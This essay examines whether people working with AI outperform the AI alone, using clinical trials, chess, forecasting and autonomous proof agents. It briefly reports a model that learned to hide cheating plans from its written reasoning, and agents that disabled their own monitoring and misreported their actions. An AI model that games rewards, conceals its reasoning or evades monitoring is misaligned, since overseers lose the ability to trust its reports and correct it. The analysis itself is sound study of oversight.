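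Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model wrote down fewer such plans but still often cheated. A company that trains its models to produce reassuring reasoning could therefore remove some of the best evidence that something is wrong.

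A rule trace always matches the rules, but MYCIN's traces left out the reasons for them, such as tetracycline's effect on children's teeth. A language model can give that reason, but its explanation doesn't establish that the reason affected its recommendation. Both kinds of explanation can run to many steps without indicating which ones matter, and a reader has to know the subject to notice what is missing.

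How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to know. A physician deciding whether to accept one recommendation can check the facts and the argument, and if both are sound, how the model arrived at them matters little. But she can't use unfaithful reasoning to predict where the model will go wrong next. If a colleague's tentative diagnosis in the notes swayed the model, its explanation may mention only symptoms. She can test this by deleting the colleague's remark and asking again several times, since the answer may vary even when the notes stay the same. This test is Level 6 on the Scorecard, and a language model makes it possible without a special interface, provided she suspects the remark.

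## Does a person with a machine do better than the machine alone?

Woods's standard was that the person and machine together should do better than either could alone. Doing better than the person alone is much easier, because a novice who copies an expert's answers improves a great deal without adding anything to them. To test Woods's standard, a study therefore has to measure how the machine does by itself, as well as how people do with and without it.

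### When an override pays

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 80, and the person is right in 6 of the 10 cases the machine gets wrong. She is then right in 74 of the other 90, which leaves 16 cases where only the machine is right. Her choices matter in these 22 cases. If she rightly overrides the machine in a share *h* of the 6 and wrongly overrides it in a share *f* of the 16, the pair scores

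90 + 6*h* − 16*f*

With *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.25, she gains 3 cases and loses 4. The pair scores 89, which is worse than the machine alone, although she is twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. For the pair to beat the machine, she would have to be more than 2.7 times as likely.

Now suppose the machine improves to 98, while the person still scores 80 and is right in one of the two cases the machine gets wrong. In 19 cases only the machine is right, so the pair gains only if *h* is more than 19 times *f*. Even if she always catches the one error, wrongly overriding one of those 19 answers cancels the gain.

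| How the person overrides | Machine right in 90 | Machine right in 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 98 |
| By tossing a coin (*h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.5) | 85 | 89 |
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.25 | 89 | 93.8 |
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 | 91.4 | 96.6 |
| Perfectly (*h* = 1, *f* = 0) | 96 | 99 |

The formula counts all errors as equally bad. If the one machine error the person can catch would do 20 times as much harm as a typical wrong override, she would be worth having even if she could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. This can justify keeping a person in a dangerous process, but only with evidence that the machine's errors do more harm than wrong overrides.

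### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person, the machine and the pair. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). If the standard deviation were 10 points, the average pair would score about 6 points above the person alone and 2 points below the better of the two alone.

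The results varied a great deal, partly with the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, pairs did worse than the better of their two members alone (−0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, pairs did better (0.19). That gain, based on only 34 comparisons, was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Showing the machine's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

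The result depended more on which member was better alone. The pair beat both members when the person was better (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine was better (−0.54). One team used the same design for several tasks. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the machine 73% and the pair 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the machine 73% and the pair 69%.

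Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This may be true, but a simpler explanation is that people usually stick to their own answers, which is a good habit only if they are better than the machine. Suppose people accept half of the machine's answers that would correct them and a tenth of those that would mislead them. If the person scores 90 alone and the machine 80, with the same overlap as before, the pair scores 91.4 and beats both. If the scores are reversed, the same habits give 87.4, below the machine's own 90.

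### Physicians with GPT-4 and its successors

In the best-known clinical trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group a physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

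The researchers carefully refined GPT-4's instructions for when it worked alone, while the physicians got a chatbot and no training in how to use it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how people asked their questions. A companion trial with 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, covered treatment and other decisions without a single right answer. In that trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, they also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

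Models newer than GPT-4 have mostly raised the scores of both assisted people and the models alone, without closing the gap between them. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answers. Their three leading diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

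People in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, well below the group that never got one. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, so the improvement within the group probably overstates the benefit. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of their 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

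*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to fill in the override formula. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a program that looks up medical texts and cites the passages it used. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

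Only the physician was right in 48 decisions, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of them, so *h* was 0.65. Only CORA was right in 171, and physicians rejected its answer in 61 of them, so *f* was 0.36. The formula predicts 644 + 31 − 61 = 614 correct decisions, and the actual number was 608. Even if the physicians had resisted all the bad advice, they would have done worse than CORA, because they turned down so much good advice.

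The cited passages made CORA more persuasive whether or not it was right. When physicians thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. These last two figures come from 48 decisions. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a high rating may partly reflect that they already found the answer convincing.

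The next table also includes *From Tool to Teammate*, the diagnosis trial that compared showing the AI's opinion before and after the clinician's own.

| Trial | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

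The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. *From Tool to Teammate* gives two figures for the AI alone, and neither workflow's score differed significantly from the AI's. But the AI's score came from only 30 responses, too few to show that people working with the AI did as well as the AI alone.

In these trials, professionals lost more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Much of the worry about decision aids concerns the second error, which participants made in the nurse study. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which 227 radiologists also gave too little weight to an AI model's output. The model read chest X-rays more accurately than most of them, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average.

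### Is the design to blame?

Cognitive systems engineers can fairly reply that most of these studies test oracle-style aids, so a poor result counts against that design and not against joint work in general. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the machine supplied its input and the person then made the final decision. Woods predicted in 1985 that such a pair was unlikely to outperform the machine alone and might do worse. His prediction held when the machine was better than the person, but it was too pessimistic about cases where the person was better, in which the pair often outperformed either one alone.

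A second part of the reply is that the "machine alone" was not entirely alone. In the clinical trials, as in the MYCIN test, the machine's score depends on the clinician who examined the patient and wrote up the case. The physician being compared with it lost one of her main advantages, because she could not see the patient or ask another question. The trials show that a model reasons better than most physicians from the same page of text, but on a ward a physician may know things that the model doesn't.

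The reply fully succeeds, however, only if some other design does better than the machine alone. The most encouraging of several studies that varied the design is *From Tool to Teammate*, which used the same set of cases as Goh and colleagues. Its customised GPT-4 compared its assessment with the clinician's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. Clinicians scored six to nine percentage points higher than those who had used the ordinary chatbot a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the physicians and graders were different, but it suggests that the workflow closed much of the gap with the machine alone.

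That design also had a flaw. The program was supposed to assess the case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so when it received the case and the answers together. Starting from the clinician's answers would make the program less likely to catch the clinician's mistakes.

Other comparisons show that the design of the collaboration matters, but they don't settle whether the pair can do better than the machine alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested AI input during and after physicians' reasoning, and physicians did better with either arrangement than they did unaided. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the machine's output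 alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other. Even so, pairs outperformed both the clinician alone and the machine alone less often than expected.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and Zhang, 2025) compared two aids for investment decisions. One built on the user's own written reasoning and led to slightly better outcomes. The other made recommendations, took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Zhang and colleagues tested four designs with airline pilots, but could not score the machine alone in the same way because most flight diversions have no single right answer.

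The largest field test used a design close to the critiquing that Woods favoured. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where a language model checked clinicians' work and warned them of problems. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits that initially drew a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had no AI, and did not test the model by itself.

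None of these studies shows a redesigned pair beating a machine that is clearly better than the person at the same task. The school is right that researchers have mostly tested the design it criticised, but it is more confident in the alternatives than the evidence yet justifies.

### Where a pair can come out ahead

Pairs are more likely to do well when they can combine answers instead of choosing between them. Suppose a good treatment plan has ten parts, and the machine proposes seven of them and the physician six, with five in common. Together they have eight. The physician only has to judge whether each addition is sensible, not which whole plan is right.

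An update to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 in which 101 American physicians wrote plans for cases adapted from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Plans improved when physicians could use GPT-5.4, but leading models working alone still did better. The physicians typically exchanged only a couple of messages with the model and left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

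This is the clearest sign in the recent trials that physicians still have something to add, but it was calculated for hypothetical plans that nobody wrote. The scoring penalised harm to patients and ignored cost, which favours long plans, and the automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the physician had only implied it. The finding fits the gains that Vaccaro and colleagues saw in creative tasks. It also fits *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, an experiment in which players guessed a hidden word after seeing the best previous guess. Mixed groups of people and AI did better than groups of either alone.

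People may also need a chance to learn where the machine fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and weren't shown the right answers. Only ten studies included such feedback. When people got both explanations and feedback, the person and machine together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.3), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other features of those ten studies could explain the difference. Many jobs, including much of medicine, also provide little feedback.

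Another option is to divide the cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the radiology study, has proposed letting the AI read the X-rays where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they were unsure. Suppose the machine from the first example has high confidence in 70 of its 100 cases and is right in 69 of them. In the other 30, the machine is right in 21 and the person in 24. Splitting the work gives 93 correct answers, compared with 90 for the machine alone, and the person reads 30 cases instead of 100. She never has to decide whether to override the machine. The plan works only if the machine's confidence is a good indicator of its accuracy and the person is more accurate than the machine on the remaining cases.

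Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the person with a second model. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, probably because their errors overlapped less. These mixed teams could outperform the best single model if a strong model did the final review. A hospital that wants someone to check its AI's plans would therefore also have to compare the physician with another model, which can check every case in seconds.

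## Team-player principles when the machine is the more competent partner

Klein, Woods and their colleagues assumed that the machine would be the weaker partner when they set out ten challenges for making it a "team player". They expected future agents to resemble a young child or a novice at best. In their icing example, the crew need a warning before the autopilot reaches its limit because they can still fly the aircraft when it can't. The researchers also wanted people to give an agent only as much freedom as they judged it competent to handle, and to restrict agents that performed badly.

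The theory behind the challenges is less one-sided, because it requires partners in a joint activity to be *mutually* directable, with each accepting some redirection from the other. Aviation already has a case where the person should give way to the machine. Airliners carry a system that detects an impending collision and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while the system instructed them to climb. They obeyed the controller, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the system.

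### Estimates and priorities

Suppose a program schedules a hospital's operating rooms better than the manager who used to do it. She can redirect it in two ways. She might change its estimate for a hip replacement from two hours to three. The program's estimates draw on thousands of past operations and are usually better than hers, so on average this kind of change makes the schedule worse. Or she might put small children first, because they cope badly with going without food before surgery, even if this leaves a room empty for half an hour. Here she is setting the hospital's priorities, and the program's better record at prediction is not a reason to overrule her.

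Both count as directability, and on an ordinary screen the user would do both by dragging an operation to another slot. A designer who wants to encourage one and discourage the other has to separate them, perhaps by asking the user whether she is changing a duration or a priority. Some corrections fall in between. For example, she may know something the program doesn't, such as that the surgeon has hurt his wrist, which is a case of what Meehl called a broken leg.

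The original papers don't draw this line, but all ten challenges can be sorted by it.

| Challenge | What it rests on | With the better scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Directability | Skill and authority | Corrections to its estimates mostly do harm. Its priorities are still the manager's to set. |
| Collaborative planning | Skill and authority | She can add facts it lacks, but gains little by reordering the day by hand. |
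| Attention management | Skill and authority | It can interrupt her less about doubtful estimates, and should save her attention for decisions only she may take. |
| Revealing status and intentions | Mostly authority | She needs to know that it is about to postpone a patient, but seldom how it estimated the length of the operation. |
| Goal negotiation | Authority | She needs to see what running late would gain and cost before she chooses. |
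| Basic Compact | Responsibility | It has to report a rule it could not keep, because she no longer checks closely enough to find out. |
| Predictability | Other people's work | Nurses need to know when tomorrow's list will stop changing. |
| Adequate models of people | Other people's work | It has to allow for what a tired team can do at the end of a long day. |
| Interpreting signals | Other people's work | A surgeon who hasn't replied may not have read the new list. |
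| Limiting the cost of coordination | The value of each exchange | Every question to the manager delays a schedule that she can seldom improve. |

All ten principles still apply, but the reasons for some of them change. The crew needed to see the autopilot's correction so that they could take over, while the manager needs to see a planned postponement because she decides whether to approve it. The principle in the last row works against the others, since coordination is harder to justify when the person has less to contribute.

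The Basic Compact matters more, and is harder to secure, when the machine is the stronger partner. Agents have misreported their own actions, as ABC News described in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), so a designer can't rely on the machine's own signals to satisfy the Compact. The hospital would want a record of schedule changes that the scheduler can't edit.

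### Chess teams

Chess tests the skill-based part of the principles almost in isolation, because the partners have no goals to negotiate. Garry Kasparov introduced matches between computer-assisted players in 1998. In the later "freestyle" tournaments, teams could use any help they liked.

The early results favoured people who worked well with machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with ordinary club-level ratings, Steven Cramton (1685) and Zackary Stephen (1398), used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their own chess skill can't explain the win, and Kasparov later credited their method of working with the machines.

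Beating other assisted teams is a lower standard than beating a computer alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares assisted teams with computers playing alone. Regan used a stronger engine from 2013 to judge 850 performances from the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's moves. When he ranked performances by average error size, the teams had slightly less than their proportional share of the top places.

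A team can find the best move more often than a computer and still lose more in total. A team that finds the best move 70 times in 100 and loses 0.2 of a pawn on each of the other moves loses 6 pawns. A computer that finds it only 60 times but loses 0.14 of a pawn on each of the others loses 5.6. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams, because many of the computers' best performances came from matches with more time per move. The comparison suggests that the teams played about as well as computers alone, which is less impressive than the legend of the amateurs implies.

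People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines freely. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that humans could no longer compete with engines from about 2005, yet it describes opening research as a collaboration between humans and engines. Edwards (2023) gives examples from his own games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one, a published analysis recommended castling, and the engines of the time also preferred it because it kept an extra pawn. But the resulting endgame was a certain draw because the defender could set up a blockade. Edwards found a rook move that led to a win too distant for those engines to calculate.

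By the time he won the 32nd world correspondence championship, neural-network engines had removed most such openings for human research. He had won a tournament in 1996 with a score of +9 (nine more wins than losses), but he won the world title with +2, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from that final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn, and still drew. Strong tournaments now sometimes end with every game drawn.

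The large number of draws doesn't prove that the person adds nothing. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, so once every team plays well enough, a small human contribution no longer shows in the results. Matches between engines have the same problem. According to The Spectator Australia, their main championship starts games from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results, and a similar event for assisted players would be a better test. Still, chess shows that a person can improve on a stronger machine's play for years, and that this can end within a few years as the machine improves.

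### Forecasts at parity

AI programs reached rough parity with professionals in forecasting more recently. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, when it was well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every program, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

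In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result on its own test, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdraws his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He does, however, work with a company that sells AI forecasts.

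None of this tests a person and machine together, but some arithmetic shows when a pair should gain. Suppose they simply average their probabilities. For any question,

squared error of the average = average of their squared errors − (difference between their forecasts)² / 4

If the person forecasts 60%, the machine forecasts 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of only 0.09. So if the two are equally accurate overall and ever disagree, averaging their forecasts is more accurate than using either alone. Averaging also improves on a more accurate machine, as long as the person's mean squared error exceeds the machine's by less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If they typically differ by 20 points, that limit is 0.02, so with a machine at 0.15 averaging helps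 if the person's error is below 0.17.

This is awkward for the school because the pair gains without the person seeing what the machine is doing, redirecting it or judging when to overrule it, so an oracle-style aid is good enough. The person is also replaceable, because another program with different errors could serve the same purpose, though it would have to be a good one. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 programs scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

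A person still has to choose what to forecast. A program might give a 90% chance that a ceasefire will "hold" under a definition that ignores drone strikes. An aid agency deciding whether to send staff would need to know about that omission, however accurate the program is.

### Choosing experiments

Research gives the partners more to negotiate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. A person or model acting as the researcher described each experiment, and the same coding agent carried it out each time and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. They compared the results with the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts.

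Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, so it typically needed less than half the processor time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, an attempt by the model cost $282 and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

People were still better at one part of the job, which was telling real improvements from lucky results. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. An expert working with such a model might therefore catch it building on a lucky result, even though the model chooses experiments more efficiently overall. Jaffe and Sherburn can't tell us how often this would happen, because they barred the experts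 from using AI to design or interpret experiments.

The test also gives some reason to think that a person who can say precisely what counts as success contributes a good deal. Normally the researcher could see how each attempt scored, but on four of the problems Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and gave only a general description of what they wanted. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts never had to work without the scores.

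People had also chosen the problems, and models seem weaker at that. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Such judgements are hard to score because experts disagree about them. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the labels, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those labels 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models were much better at identifying a field's general directions than its concrete approaches.

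The last two measure agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than its judges would score badly. If choosing fruitful questions is a skill, models may learn it, as they learned to choose experiments. But no benchmark score would give a model the authority to decide what a university or a patients' charity wants to learn about.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

In September 2026 agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes 11 days of largely autonomous work started by one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

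No one could supervise this by reading the proof. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, a loss of common ground among machines. The researchers then moved to a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on and tracks which remain unproved. This makes progress observable without anyone following the reasoning, and Lean checks whether each piece is correct.

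In November the company repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. They finished in 28.7 hours, produced a third as much output and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The run used a newer model and began with 47 results from the first proof, so we can't attribute the improvement to the researcher's absence.

People still directed the November run, but mostly before it began. They supplied 60 statements to prove and the definitions those statements used, and made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The definitions are especially important because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem if a definition is subtly wrong. People also denied the agents internet access and had a separate program check every command before it ran. These limits resemble the policies Klein and colleagues recommended. During the work, the agents coordinated through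 a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

Mathematics is unusually favourable to this arrangement. A hospital has no equivalent of Lean for a treatment plan, and its goals can change overnight.

### Losing the skill to check

Where no such check exists, the person may have to catch the machine's errors, and working with the machine may weaken her ability to do so. Woods had no figures for lost skill in 1985. The best-known recent figures come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025).

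Four Polish centres introduced a program that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. Doctors used it for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared only the examinations done without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

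The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the program, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Lost skill can't easily explain that drop if the program helps at all, but a heavier workload or different patients could. Three months is also a short time for doctors this experienced to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the highlight, a habit that could fade after a few weeks without it.

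The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it does not yet prove deskilling. Even if the whole effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without the program. Where the program is always available, the effect matters little for the growths it highlights, but may matter more for the ones it misses if doctors have stopped searching for themselves.

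### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of the school's position a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and policing. These systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

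The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article combines authority and competence, which the scheduling example separates. A hospital can grant authority with a memo and a stop button, but competence is harder to supply if the system is better than anyone on the staff. Appointing the most senior person may not be enough. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from a machine's mistakes. A hospital would have to test its overseers on cases where the system is wrong.

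### Three positions

One argument for keeping the principles as written starts from Billings's rule that responsibility requires authority. A patient's family can't hold a scheduling program to account, so a person must be accountable, and that person must be able to see what the program is doing and stop it. Competence is also specific to the conditions under which it was tested. If the hospital opens a new wing, the program's estimates may suddenly become worse than the manager's, and she will notice only if she has kept monitoring them.

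This argument is persuasive about letting the operator see what the machine is doing and stop it. It is weaker about letting her correct the machine's judgement, because an override she lacks the skill to use well recreates the double bind. Bainbridge's objection, that an operator can't check a computer that considers more factors than she can, also applies. Anyone who wants operators to keep this part of the job has to give them regular practice without the machine.

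Others would reduce the principles to setting goals and limits. The proof of Fermat's theorem and the experiments in TasteVal fit this view, since people chose the problem and the boundaries and models did most or all of the remaining work. This view also gives people a role that doesn't depend on being better than the machine at anything. But people often discover what they want only when they see the work, as in the design meeting about the Space Shuttle motor display. The hospital manager may not think of a rule about hungry children until she sees a four-year-old at the end of the list. So setting goals and limits requires more observability than supporters of this view may expect, and a way to change the instructions partway through.

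The most radical position is that human involvement during the work is now a burden and should be dropped. Its supporters can cite the school's own challenge of limiting the cost of coordination. When the machine is right far more often than the person, overrides lower the score even if the person is fairly good at spotting the machine's errors, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In the November proof, any pause for a researcher's approval would have held up as many as 1,000 agents, and Lean would have caught an invalid step anyway. The argument is hard to rebut for work like this, which has a fixed goal and an automatic check.

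A manager whose program draws up the daily list of patients could approve its rules once a year and never look at a list, and most days would probably go better that way. But a list can satisfy every rule and still postpone the same patient for a third time, because nobody thought to write a rule about it. She could prevent that by checking only the postponements, which might take her five minutes a day.
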